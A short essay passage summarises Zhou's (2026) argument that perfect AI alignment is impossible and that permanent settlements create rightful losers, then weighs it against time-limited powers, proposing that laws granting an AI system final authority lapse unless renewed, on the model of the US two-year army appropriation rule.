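Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, argues that perfect alignment is impossible because no complex mind fully agrees with itself, let alone with the rest of humanity. In Zhou's view, every person and every group is a coalition of competing wills, so a permanent settlement creates permanent losers, who are right to reject it. Zhou adds that nobody owes allegiance to a single power that claims to act for all, and writes, "I do not consent."

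No political system can wait for unanimous consent, so one refusal can't settle the matter. Zhou's argument is still very strong against "God", because the people who lost out under it could never try again, but it is weaker against limited powers that expire. Under the US Constitution, Congress can't fund an army for more than two years at a time, because the founders feared a permanent one. A legislature could likewise require that any law giving an AI system final authority over something lapse unless the next legislature renews it. Renewal might become a formality, as it has for the army, and the rule wouldn't cover authority that AI acquired without a law.
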